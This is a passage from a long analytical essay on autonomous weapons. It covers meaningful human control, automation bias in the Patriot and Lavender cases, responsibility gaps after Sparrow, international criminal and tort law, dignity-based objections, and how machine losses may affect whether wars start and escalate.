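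The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so in circumstances that could have arisen as well as those that did. If children were at the target, the system would detect them and the attack would stop. If there were none, it would not report any. A drone that killed only soldiers because nobody else came by has not met this condition. Researchers found that an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background, so it had not met the condition either.

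Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them to account for its effects. The standard comparison is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, a commander could be in control of a drone that is out of radio contact, provided she understood it well enough when she launched it.

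The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know that a drone mistakes shepherds for soldiers but assume the commander will allow for this, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the drone. Then none of them meets the condition, even if they meant no harm. A commander is more likely to make this mistake if her weapon is unpredictable or hard to explain, which is why the deletions from the UN text matter.

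Control in this sense doesn't make an attack lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, because it does what she intends and she knows what it will do. The organisers of the reported test near Bakhmut may have met both conditions if they knew that the drones would attack everybody in the area.

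### The standards applied to the four orders

| The order | Article 36's standard | The American standard | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Destroy the tank at the north end of the bridge" | Met, if the officer is well informed | Met | Met, if the drone reliably stays on that tank |
| "Destroy any tank in this valley between four and six" | Depends on whether this is one attack or several | Probably met in an empty valley | Met, if the drone recognises tanks and the officer knows its limits |
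| "Keep this road closed tonight" | Not met unless somebody considers each attack | Arguable either way | Not shown for any existing system |
| "Take the village" | Not met | Very hard to defend | Not shown for any existing system |

The valley order is the hardest to classify. Striking five tanks driving in a column could count as one attack. But if the drones find one tank at 4:10 and another beside a farmhouse at 5:30, the second attack requires a new judgment about the farmhouse, which the order doesn't provide for.

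The UN draft's rule about mission parameters matters for the order to close the road. Software that interprets "closed" as "no vehicle may pass" has worked out its own target profile, which raises the question of whether it changed the parameters or only filled them in. The rule appears to have survived in some form, because Turkey said on the last day that paragraph 36(d) permits autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised. Turkey's examples were self-protection and navigation. A state defending its use of planning software could try to add replanning after a shell has destroyed the barrier to that list, although the new plan may endanger different people.

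### Control through the order itself

Defenders of autonomous weapons often reply that the commander exercises control by writing the order. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. People can control something without steering it at the time. An artillery officer controls a shell that nobody can call back.
2. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon fixes the area, the time, the type of target and the limits on force.
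3. If the weapon stays within those limits, it makes only attacks that the commander has allowed.
4. So the commander controls the attacks.

Roorda, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, argued that NATO's procedures for choosing targets provide enough control even if nobody is involved when the weapon attacks. Israel likewise told the expert group that people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide whether to activate it.

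The first step is right, and it shows that an attack doesn't always need somebody's approval moments beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept it too, but they object on practical grounds that following a procedure doesn't ensure that a general understands the weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to assess before a launch. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law where it will be used, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off immediately.

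Allowing an attack is different from deciding on it. An artillery officer knows roughly where a shell will land and what is there. Someone who orders autonomous weapons to close a road allows a huge range of outcomes, from no shots fired to a burning bus, and the order doesn't determine which will happen.

A commander's control depends on how many decisions the software makes as well as how difficult they are. Suppose that for each vehicle on the road there is an independent 1% chance that the software will do something the commander would have forbidden. If one vehicle comes, there is a 99% chance that she would have allowed what the software does. If 60 come, the chance of at least one decision she would have forbidden is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. The figures are invented, but they show why the ICRC and several states wanted the UN text to limit the number of engagements as well as the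 area and time.

Commanders already give human subordinates general orders without approving every shot, and nobody concludes that they have lost control of the army. This is the best reply to the objection that humans lose control of weapons when nobody approves each target. But a general order to a lieutenant moves human judgement down the chain of command, whereas the same order to a drone may remove it. A lieutenant who has to decide whether to fire on a van still looks at it and makes a judgement. If the order leaves that decision to software, perhaps no person does, unless the people who designed the drone and wrote the order anticipated that van.

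### Whether approving each target is real control

Requiring a person to approve each target helps only if that person would sometimes refuse, and for the right reasons. Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must be more than somebody pressing a button when a computer prompts them. The danger is *automation bias*, which Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it.

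Human approval of each target protects civilians far more when the person's mistakes are independent of the software's. Suppose software wrongly flags 2% of the civilians it sees, and a person judging those cases independently would wrongly approve 10% of them. Together they would endanger 0.2% of the civilians, a tenth as many as the software alone. If the person approves whatever the software proposes, the figure stays at 2%. It also stays close to 2% if the person is careful but sees only the same blurred image that caused the software's error.

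*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected people's answers. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could leave operators more trusting than no course. However, the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

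*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested decisions to kill in a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. After each choice, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Real targeting software is much better than random, so deferring to it would often make people more accurate. But the experiment shows that human approval offers little protection when the software is wrong, which is the only time that approval is needed.

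### The Patriot and Lavender

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile heading for the battery, and the jet did not return the coded signal that would have identified it as friendly. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Eleven days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

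Automation bias is only part of the explanation. Even a sceptical crew would have seen a missile symbol and no reply, with a minute to find out more, and could have died if they wrongly held fire. The lesson is perhaps more about organisations than individuals, since the army had taught its crews the habit that weakened their supervision. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use army and navy air-defence incidents as one of three case studies, and argue that training, design and procedures can reduce the bias.

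In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, relying on six anonymous intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of its identifications were mistaken. They also said that people often spent around 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. Lieber Institute commentators repeat the main figures and describe the operators as often little more than a rubber stamp.

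The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether somebody is one. It said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts have to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the army has not published its records and the six officers are anonymous. Their accounts still make a serious case because they agree on the details.

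If their account is right, spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people would take one analyst about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, although the army did not attack everyone on the list. Checking a target's sex could reveal an error if the software had picked a woman, but not if it had mistaken a man for a militant, however carefully the officer checked.

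Lavender suggested targets but did not fire at them, so by every official definition it is not an autonomous weapon. Yet an officer who approves each of its suggestions in 20 seconds may exercise less judgement than one who spends an afternoon checking that a valley has no civilians in it, then sends in drones that choose which tanks to attack. A rule that only requires somebody to approve each target would permit the first officer's approach and forbid the second's.

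### How many drones one person can supervise

Roboticists use a formula to estimate how many machines one person can run. If each robot can work for a time *N* without attention and then needs a person for a time *I*, one person can manage about 1 + *N*/*I* robots. For example, one person can manage about six drones if each can operate alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help.

Better software increases *N*, which can then become large. In *OFFSET*'s final experiment, one person directed a swarm of 130 real vehicles while Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from body sensors. The commander was often overloaded, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed the missions. This is good evidence that one person can direct more than a hundred robots. But printed markers stood in for hostile people, so the commander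 did not have to judge who was hostile.

A supervisor needs time to judge each target, and better flight software doesn't shorten it. Suppose fifty drones each find six possible targets an hour. One supervisor would have to make 300 decisions an hour, or one every 12 seconds without a break. If a proper check takes two minutes, the same person can make 30 decisions an hour, enough for five drones. Possible targets also tend to appear together, such as when a convoy arrives, so even five drones might be too many at the busiest times. An army could add supervisors, but it often buys swarms because it is short of people.

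Supervisors also find it harder to stay alert as the software becomes more reliable, because they go longer without finding an error. An army can counter this by showing them fake targets that a careful supervisor should reject, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons.

### Why armies drop the link

Any supervision requires a working link to the weapon, but jamming and speed give armies reasons to operate without one. According to Tan, Russia's V2U drone reportedly selects and attacks targets where jamming prevents radio control.

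Jamming doesn't always force the choice. Both Russia and Ukraine fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that trails behind them. Jammers can't affect the fibre, but it can snag or break, and its length limits how far the drone can go. A relay drone can sometimes restore a radio link.

Speed is a stronger argument for removing human control from some weapons than from others. In Geneva, Ireland proposed that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore answered that threats to an air-defence system arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Singapore is right about missiles, since one flying at 700 metres a second covers 14 kilometres in 20 seconds. But a van driving towards a roadblock at 40 kilometres an hour takes 90 seconds to cover the last kilometre, which is enough time for a person with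 a clear picture to look and decide. General orders mostly concern roads, houses and villages, where a delay of a few minutes is often acceptable. The reasons for operating without a link to a human there are jamming and a shortage of supervisors.

### What control before launch can replace

Officers can do much of their supervision before launch. They can decide which kinds of object are lawful targets, choose an area without civilians, set how certain the software must be, and test it under similar conditions. They can also make the surroundings easier for the machine to handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists could still be under control if it has a separate lane. Similarly, a drone that can't cope with civilians could be under control in an evacuated valley.

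iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, describes a weakness of such limits in a statement on what it calls "boxed autonomy". Restricting where and when a weapon operates may reduce the harm it does, but doesn't make its behaviour within those limits any more predictable. This is less of a problem when the limits are tight than when they let a weapon operate on a public road for a whole night.

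Preparation also can't account for later events, such as a soldier surrendering or a road closure that leaves a family only one way out of town. Either the machine must recognise these events and respond as the commander would have wanted, which is the tracking condition, or a person must still be able to step in. Software that meets this condition when ordered to attack tanks in a valley may fail it when ordered to attack vans on a road, so a commander can't rely on its record with one order when giving another.

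One practical compromise is to narrow the drones' orders whenever the radio link fails. While the captain can answer, the drones may watch the road, warn drivers and propose attacks. When they lose contact, they may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and must let everything else pass. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to such objects at all times. Under either rule, an enemy could jam the radio and send troops through in ordinary vans. An army that expects this will want its drones to stop the vans too, which risks killing families who are trying to leave.

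## Responsibility for the deaths, and respect for the people killed

Some philosophers think that if drones guarding a closed road killed a family trying to leave, nobody could fairly be blamed, and that this alone makes fully autonomous weapons wrong. They call the lack of anyone to blame a *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 when writing about harm done by machines that learn. Others object even when the weapons kill only enemy soldiers, because they think a machine should never decide to kill a person.

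### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument about responsibility comes from Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, run by advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine hasn't malfunctioned. It knows that they have surrendered, and kills them for a reason, perhaps to avoid the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

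1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmers can't, if they warned the buyers of the weapon's limits, or if it has learned to make choices that they could not predict.
3. The commander can't, because her orders influenced what the machine did but did not determine it.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it.
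5. Therefore using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow defends the first step mainly as a matter of respect. He argues that if nobody takes responsibility for killing the enemy, we treat them like vermin, and that their relatives are also entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows for accidents, and objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

On the fourth step, Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the machine suffer, in a way that people would regret if it turned out to be innocent. But a machine like that would matter morally as much as a soldier does, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would gain nothing. He compares autonomous weapons that haven't reached that point to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to deserve punishment.

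This argument doesn't apply to every autonomous weapon. Sparrow accepted that the weapons of 2007 were much like other long-range weapons that may go astray. His imaginary aircraft has reasons of its own, unlike a drone that dives at anything resembling a tank. Planning software that is given the order "keep this road closed" and classifies vans as a threat comes closer to having its own reasons, although the captain still sets its goal.

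### Whether the commander can answer for it

Most critics attack the third step. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander controls what matters, which is whether to switch the weapon on. She knows that it will act by itself and may make mistakes, so it is fair to blame her for them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Kony is plainly responsible for the killings they committed. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to a person or machine that isn't competent to use it.

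This is a good answer to Sparrow's own example, at least if the commander knew that the aircraft might massacre prisoners. It is less convincing if she had good grounds to trust the weapon. Every driver knows that they might kill a pedestrian, but we normally blame only drivers who were careless. A captain who launches a well-tested drone in a suitable place must answer for taking the risk, but she is not as guilty as someone who chose to kill.

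Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing, such as a general, could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. Because she volunteered, it would be less unfair to hold her responsible for something she didn't control. Accepting responsibility would probably also make her careful about where she sends the drones. But a volunteer can't take on somebody else's guilt, any more than a father can serve his son's prison sentence, and if nobody did anything wrong, there is no guilt to take on. She can still accept a duty to explain, apologise and resign.

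Some philosophers think war needs no new theory of blame. Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that our existing moral understanding of war can settle who is to blame when an autonomous weapon wrongfully kills someone. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly treats AI as the latest step, after artillery and strategic bombing, in a long trend that has moved those who use force farther from their victims without changing the moral structure of war. This view is plausible for a drone sent to attack tanks, but less so for one acting on a general order, which may not even specify what kind of target to attack.

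### A family on the road

A hypothetical case shows how criminal law would apply. A captain orders a drone swarm to keep a road closed until dawn. At three in the morning, a van drives around the barrier. The software classifies it as a threat, and a drone destroys it, killing a couple and their three children.

The captain helped to cause these deaths, but that alone doesn't make her a criminal. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that a court also needs intent, knowledge or recklessness. Which of these is enough depends on the law the court applies. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, normally requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Additional Protocol I requires a wilful act, and lawyers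 have read this to include recklessness, as Bo (2022) notes in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Recklessness here means accepting that something may happen without being certain that it will.

| What the captain had in mind | International Criminal Court | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the drones to kill families, or was virtually certain they would | Guilty | Guilty |
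| She knew of a serious risk to families and accepted it | Probably not guilty, though lawyers disagree | May be guilty |
| She should have thought of the risk but didn't | Not guilty | Not guilty, but may face military discipline |
| She had good reason to think that families were safe | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Bo expects most real cases to involve risks that somebody dismissed or never noticed, partly because these weapons are hard to understand and attacks happen fast. Even a lower standard might not help much. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of an earlier article by Bo, most people working with such a machine would not meet that standard, because the machine changes the conditions in which they think and decide.

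Whether a commander knows that civilians will die also depends on how many operations the commander orders. Suppose this kind of operation kills a family on one night in 200. The captain, who runs it once, faces a 0.5% chance of that happening. A general who orders it 1,000 times should expect about five such nights, and the chance of having none is 0.995^1000, or less than 1%. The general can therefore be virtually certain that at least one family will die, although nobody knows which. A court probably wouldn't convict on this basis, since any large bombing campaign makes some civilian deaths nearly certain. But the calculation suggests that the people who choose the policy may have better grounds than the captain for knowing that it will kill families.

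The captain may have been watching the van on video and able to stop the drone. Bo points out that the war-crimes provisions refer to launching or directing attacks, not failing to stop them, and that neither treaty makes it a crime to neglect precautions. But most national legal systems treat a failure to act like an act when the person had a duty to act. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on this, and scholars disagree about what the deletion means. In any case, the charge requires that the captain could have intervened, so it would fail if jamming had cut her link.

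Command responsibility is hard to apply to a captain who was careless with a drone. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders are responsible for the crimes of forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable measures. This requires someone to have committed a crime, and a drone has no criminal intent. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, adds that the doctrine presupposes a relationship between people, and that controlling a weapon is a different kind of control. If a sergeant holding the road had murdered the family, the captain could be guilty for ignoring warnings about him, but if she ignores warnings about software, prosecutors have to show that she was reckless herself, and even that might not be enough at the International Criminal Court.

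Suppose instead that the captain had named the target, ordering a drone to destroy this particular van because an informant said it was carrying ammunition. The law is the same, but the case is much easier to investigate. A court can examine what the informant told her, how reliable he was, and whether she ignored a report of children getting in. If her belief was honest and reasonable, she is not guilty, and there may again be nobody to blame. But naming the target does guarantee that somebody formed a belief about this van that other people can test, whereas under the road order the captain had no belief about it.

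Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, makes the same point about the Russian drone that killed three people at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators, he writes, "selected a target category, not a victim". He concludes that law based on individual intent can't deal with such killings. That seems too quick, because a gas station in a city is normally a civilian object, and prosecutors could ask why anyone attacked it, regardless of who died.

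Unpredictable software might also help people who commit war crimes deliberately to avoid responsibility. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, considers people who use a learning system to commit a war crime. An officer who wanted wounded enemies dead could release such a weapon near them and later say that nobody could have known what it would do.

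### Sharing responsibility, or paying without fault

Sparrow considers the programmers, the commander and the machine separately. But the people who collected the training pictures, tested the drones, approved them and wrote the order may all have contributed to the family's death. In a 2025 article, Bo argues that courts should look at this whole chain, in which people's choices and the software shape each other. She points to aviation, where inquiries kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

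A person who absorbs the blame for a whole system in this way is a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The term also appears in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of swarms for disaster relief, which separates four gaps that people tend to run together:

- Nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- Nobody can explain the decision to those it affected.
- Public institutions give citizens no explanation.
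- Nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm beforehand.

Explaining an attack, preventing one and assigning blame for it call for different measures. If the drones keep readable logs, investigators can explain to the relatives why the software classified the van as a threat, even if nobody deserves punishment. An officer whose job is to look for known faults before each launch might have prevented the attack. Sharing responsibility works well for explanation and prevention but less well for blame, because when twenty people each make a small and reasonable choice, their choices together don't make any one of them guilty.

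In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) agrees with Sparrow that it would be unjust to punish individuals for deaths that they neither intended nor recklessly risked, but she denies that this is a reason to ban the weapons. She proposes instead that states should be strictly liable in tort for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong, for which someone owes compensation without being a criminal, and strict liability means that states would have to pay even if nobody had been careless.

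Strict liability would affect how often armies use the weapons, as well as how carefully. If a state had to pay only for carelessness, it would owe nothing as long as its army took every reasonable precaution, whether the army closed one road or a hundred. Under strict liability, the state would pay for each family killed, so it would have a reason to close fewer roads.

States sometimes pay compensation already. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million over the airliner that the USS *Vincennes* had shot down, without admitting fault. Nobody in the Navy was publicly punished. Crootof thinks states might pay more readily if payment did not label them as criminals. A second article, *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), extends the idea to lawful attacks that harm civilians. The relatives of the family in the van would then receive money whether the captain was criminal, careless or unlucky.

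The obvious weakness of a new right to compensation is enforcement. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guaranteed adequate accountability, and the new right would need a court that could order payment. When Crootof wrote in 2016, only 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. She suggests a special tribunal where independent representatives could sue for the victims, but Russia seems unlikely to appear before one over Zaporizhzhia. Compensation also gives relatives only part of what Sparrow thinks they are owed. They learn which state was responsible and receive its money, but nobody has to give them a reason for the killing.

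### Gaps that human armies leave

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that the gap in responsibility left by autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the one left by human soldiers. A soldier who fires on a school bus, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime. The American strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Bo, replying to Heller, agrees that human armies leave such gaps but does not accept that they are inevitable. She suspects that deaths described as "mistakes" often result from failures of a whole system. When she wrote, no court had heard a war-crimes case over an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software.

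The responsibility gap can grow as a share of deaths while shrinking in number. Suppose that soldiers guarding roads kill ten families a year, four through crimes and six through mistakes for which nobody is to blame, and that machines would kill five, all through such mistakes. Using machines would raise the share of killings with nobody to blame from 60% to 100%, but reduce the number of such killings from six to five. Sparrow's first step would rule out the machines, since they typically leave nobody to blame, but it's hard to see why a family who had to use the road would prefer the soldiers. The first step therefore can't be an absolute requirement unless having someone to blame matters more than staying alive.

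Simpson and Müller turn this thought into a theory by comparing weapons to bridges. An engineer builds a bridge to a required level of reliability. She is to blame if she uses too much sand in the concrete and the bridge collapses, but nobody is to blame if it meets the standard and a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys it. In the same way, governments would have to set a standard for how reliably a robot attacks only combatants, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the robot only where that standard applies. If they all did so and the robot still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame, and using it could still have been right.

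Whether that is acceptable depends on how the robot changes people's risks. Simpson and Müller borrow a puzzle in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another leaves only 11 deaths but makes the risk five times higher for one million people. Most of us object to the second policy because it sacrifices some people for the rest. A third policy removes the risk for ten million people and halves it for the others, leaving ten deaths. It is unequal, but nobody is worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons resemble this third policy if enemy civilians face less risk from robots than from a human army and soldiers on the robots' side face none. They also require the risk to civilians to be as low as the technology allows.

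This is the most careful defence of the weapons against Sparrow, but it depends on a comparison that nobody has measured. The comparison has to cover the whole war, because the defence can also fail in a way that accuracy tests wouldn't reveal. If robots halve the danger to civilians in each operation and an army then carries out three times as many, the total danger rises by half.

### Killed by a machine's decision

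An enemy soldier asleep in his tent is a lawful target, and a drone that kills him has made no mistake. Christof Heyns, who was then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, and the philosopher Peter Asaro nevertheless argued in the early 2010s that such a killing can wrong him. The argument goes something like this:

1. Even a person it is lawful to kill has dignity, so others must treat him as a person and not as an object.
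2. This requires a human being to consider whether to kill him, and to be able to decide against it.
3. A fully autonomous weapon kills him because sensor readings match a profile, without any human being considering him.
4. So the killing violates his dignity, even if it is lawful and the machine made no error.

Asaro argued from human rights law that taking a life is arbitrary unless a human has made the judgement, much as a fair trial needs a judge and not only a correct verdict. The comparison has limits, because human soldiers don't give their enemies a hearing either.

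The standard objection is that accepted weapons fail the same test. Artillery crews shell trenches without considering the individual soldiers in them, and a missile has no capacity to hesitate. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) tried to defend a moral difference between autonomous weapons and those that armies already accept. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call this difference illusory in a reply also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016). They read Sparrow as arguing that autonomous weapons either fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers or convey disrespect, and they answer that widely accepted weapons are no better.

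One could accept that landmines, at least, also violate dignity. Sparrow had already argued in *Killer Robots* that mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. But few people would condemn all artillery on these grounds. A more modest second step would require only that somebody consider the people in the target area as a group. A gunner shelling a trench can meet this requirement, and so can an officer who watches a valley all afternoon before ordering drones to attack the tanks in it. The captain on the road can't, because she never considered the people in the van or decided that vans should be attacked. The dignity argument is therefore a stronger objection to general orders than to autonomous weapons as such.

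It is also unclear how much human attention is worth to the person who dies. The Russian operators in Kherson looked at a woman walking her dog, and then dropped explosives on her. Their attention gave her a chance of mercy, but they didn't treat her with respect. If attention matters because it offers a chance of mercy, one can compare it with other ways of keeping people alive, such as a machine that doesn't attack civilians. If deliberation matters even when it saves nobody, the argument implies that people should accept a higher risk of death so that a human being will have thought about killing them.

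### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and Jenkins, together with Bradley Strawser, made a different objection in 2015 and gave two arguments for it. The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules can't have it. Like the similar argument about proportionality, this was stronger before language models, which learn from examples instead of hand-written rules. Finding out whether these models judge well enough to be trusted with killing now depends more on testing them than on philosophy.

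The second argument applies even if a machine would make exactly the decisions that a good soldier would. A racist might join the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but obey every law and shoot only lawful targets. Most of us would be disturbed by sending him into battle if someone else could go. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser infer that it matters why someone kills as well as whom. A machine can't act for moral reasons, so there is always something wrong with letting it decide to kill, though other considerations may outweigh this.

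The example doesn't quite support the conclusion. The racist probably disturbs us because he has terrible reasons, whereas a machine has none. A rifle has no reasons either, and when one is used we ask about the reasons of the person holding it.

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard goes further and rejects both the right-reasons argument and Sparrow's responsibility gap. He thinks both rely on the idea that the machine makes real decisions but can't be responsible for them. If the machine is a genuine agent, it can be responsible, and if it isn't, its "decisions" are ultimately those of the people who built and sent it, whose reasons we can judge in the ordinary way.

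Robillard seems right that a machine can't be enough of an agent to break the link between human beings and the deaths, yet too little of one to bear responsibility in their place. This answer is convincing for a drone whose makers and commander decided what it would attack, but less satisfying for the van. The decision to destroy the van may ultimately have been human, spread over programmers, testers, generals and the captain, but none of them had a reason for killing this family because none of them had ever thought about it.

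### The moral case for using them

Supporters of autonomous weapons rely on two duties that most people accept. The first is not to risk soldiers' lives unnecessarily. In 2010, Strawser argued that it is wrong to order people to take deadly risks that do not help achieve a just aim. An army that has a robot for defusing bombs should not send a person to do it by hand, and Strawser thought the same principle could require armies to use remotely piloted drones.

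Remote pilots are already safe, so this principle supports *autonomous* drones only where remote control isn't possible. It also can't justify shifting the danger onto civilians. Simpson and Müller explicitly reject doing this, although some philosophers of war would allow it.

Attackers also have a duty to choose the available weapon that will harm the fewest civilians, as in Wood's example of the command centre. If an autonomous drone would kill two bystanders and an artillery barrage would kill twenty, rejecting the drone for the sake of dignity would lead to about eighteen more deaths. Very few people would accept that. This is the best argument for autonomous weapons, but it has to be made case by case, with evidence about the actual alternatives, including piloted drones.

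Both duties also assume an army trying to fight justly. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the main threat from autonomous weapons may be their use by criminals and other armed groups outside governments.

### What would remain if the machines were perfect

A drone that never mistook a protected person or object for a lawful target could still misread an order or launch an attack that would kill too many bystanders, so it helps to consider a second hypothetical machine that also judges every attack as well as the best human commander would.

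| The objection | With perfect recognition | With perfect judgement as well |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is to blame for wrongful deaths | Survives | Fails, because the machine causes no wrongful deaths |
| Civilians harmed in war get no compensation | Survives | Survives, because lawful attacks also kill bystanders |
| Moral judgement can't be reduced to rules | Survives | Fails |
| No human being considered the person killed | Survives | Survives |
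| The machine doesn't act for the right reasons | Survives | Survives |

Sparrow wanted somebody to be responsible even for lawful killings, but this is no longer difficult with the second machine. Its commander can predict that it will attack only when an excellent officer would, so she can accept responsibility for what it does without taking a reckless risk. Compensation is a problem with all weapons, so it would not count against this one.

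The remaining arguments, about dignity and the right reasons, don't depend on the state of the technology, so no test result could refute them. Anyone convinced by them has grounds for a permanent ban on using such weapons against people. But if a machine made no wrongful attacks, the ban would require armies to give it up and go back to soldiers, who do make them. Armies don't face that choice with the machines of 2026. The road order gives the captain no good way to predict which vans the drones will attack, and the responsibility problem is serious enough without any appeal to dignity.

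## Effects on the start, speed and spread of war, and on power at home

Even drones that judged every attack as well as the best human commander could make the world more dangerous. A government might use them to start a war it would never have asked soldiers to fight, and two armies of drones might escalate a clash before anyone could stop it. Terrorists might get hold of the drones, or a president might send them against protesters. The evidence is much stronger for some of these worries than for others.

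### Wars without one's own dead

When leaders expect to lose less in a war, more wars look worth starting. Say a leader values an island at 100, gives an invasion a 60% chance of success, and counts the likely deaths of her soldiers as a loss of 70. The invasion is worth 60 − 70 = −10, so she leaves the island alone. If machines do most of the fighting and the expected loss falls to 30, the invasion is worth 60 − 30 = +30.

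Research on remotely piloted drones partly supports this. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were readier to send drones than crewed aircraft. But people who would send a drone would not necessarily start a war, and some of the research the paper cites suggests that the public cares more about a war's aims and chances of success than about casualties. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of dead and wounded, so fear of losses doesn't restrain every government. This fear probably matters most where leaders face elections and a free press, so machines might weaken this restraint most in democracies.

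Using replaceable machines instead of people can also keep a crisis from escalating. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump remarked that "we had nobody in the drone". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident could have led to a wider war if the aircraft had been crewed.

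Lin-Greenberg tested this idea by randomly dividing 28 people with military experience into seven teams and giving each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. None of the four teams that had lost a Predator drone recommended a military strike, while all three teams that had lost a similar aircraft with a crew of four did. If three teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that random assignment would have given the crewed aircraft to exactly those three is 1 in 35. In a survey, 158 American officers also preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when its pilot had been rescued.

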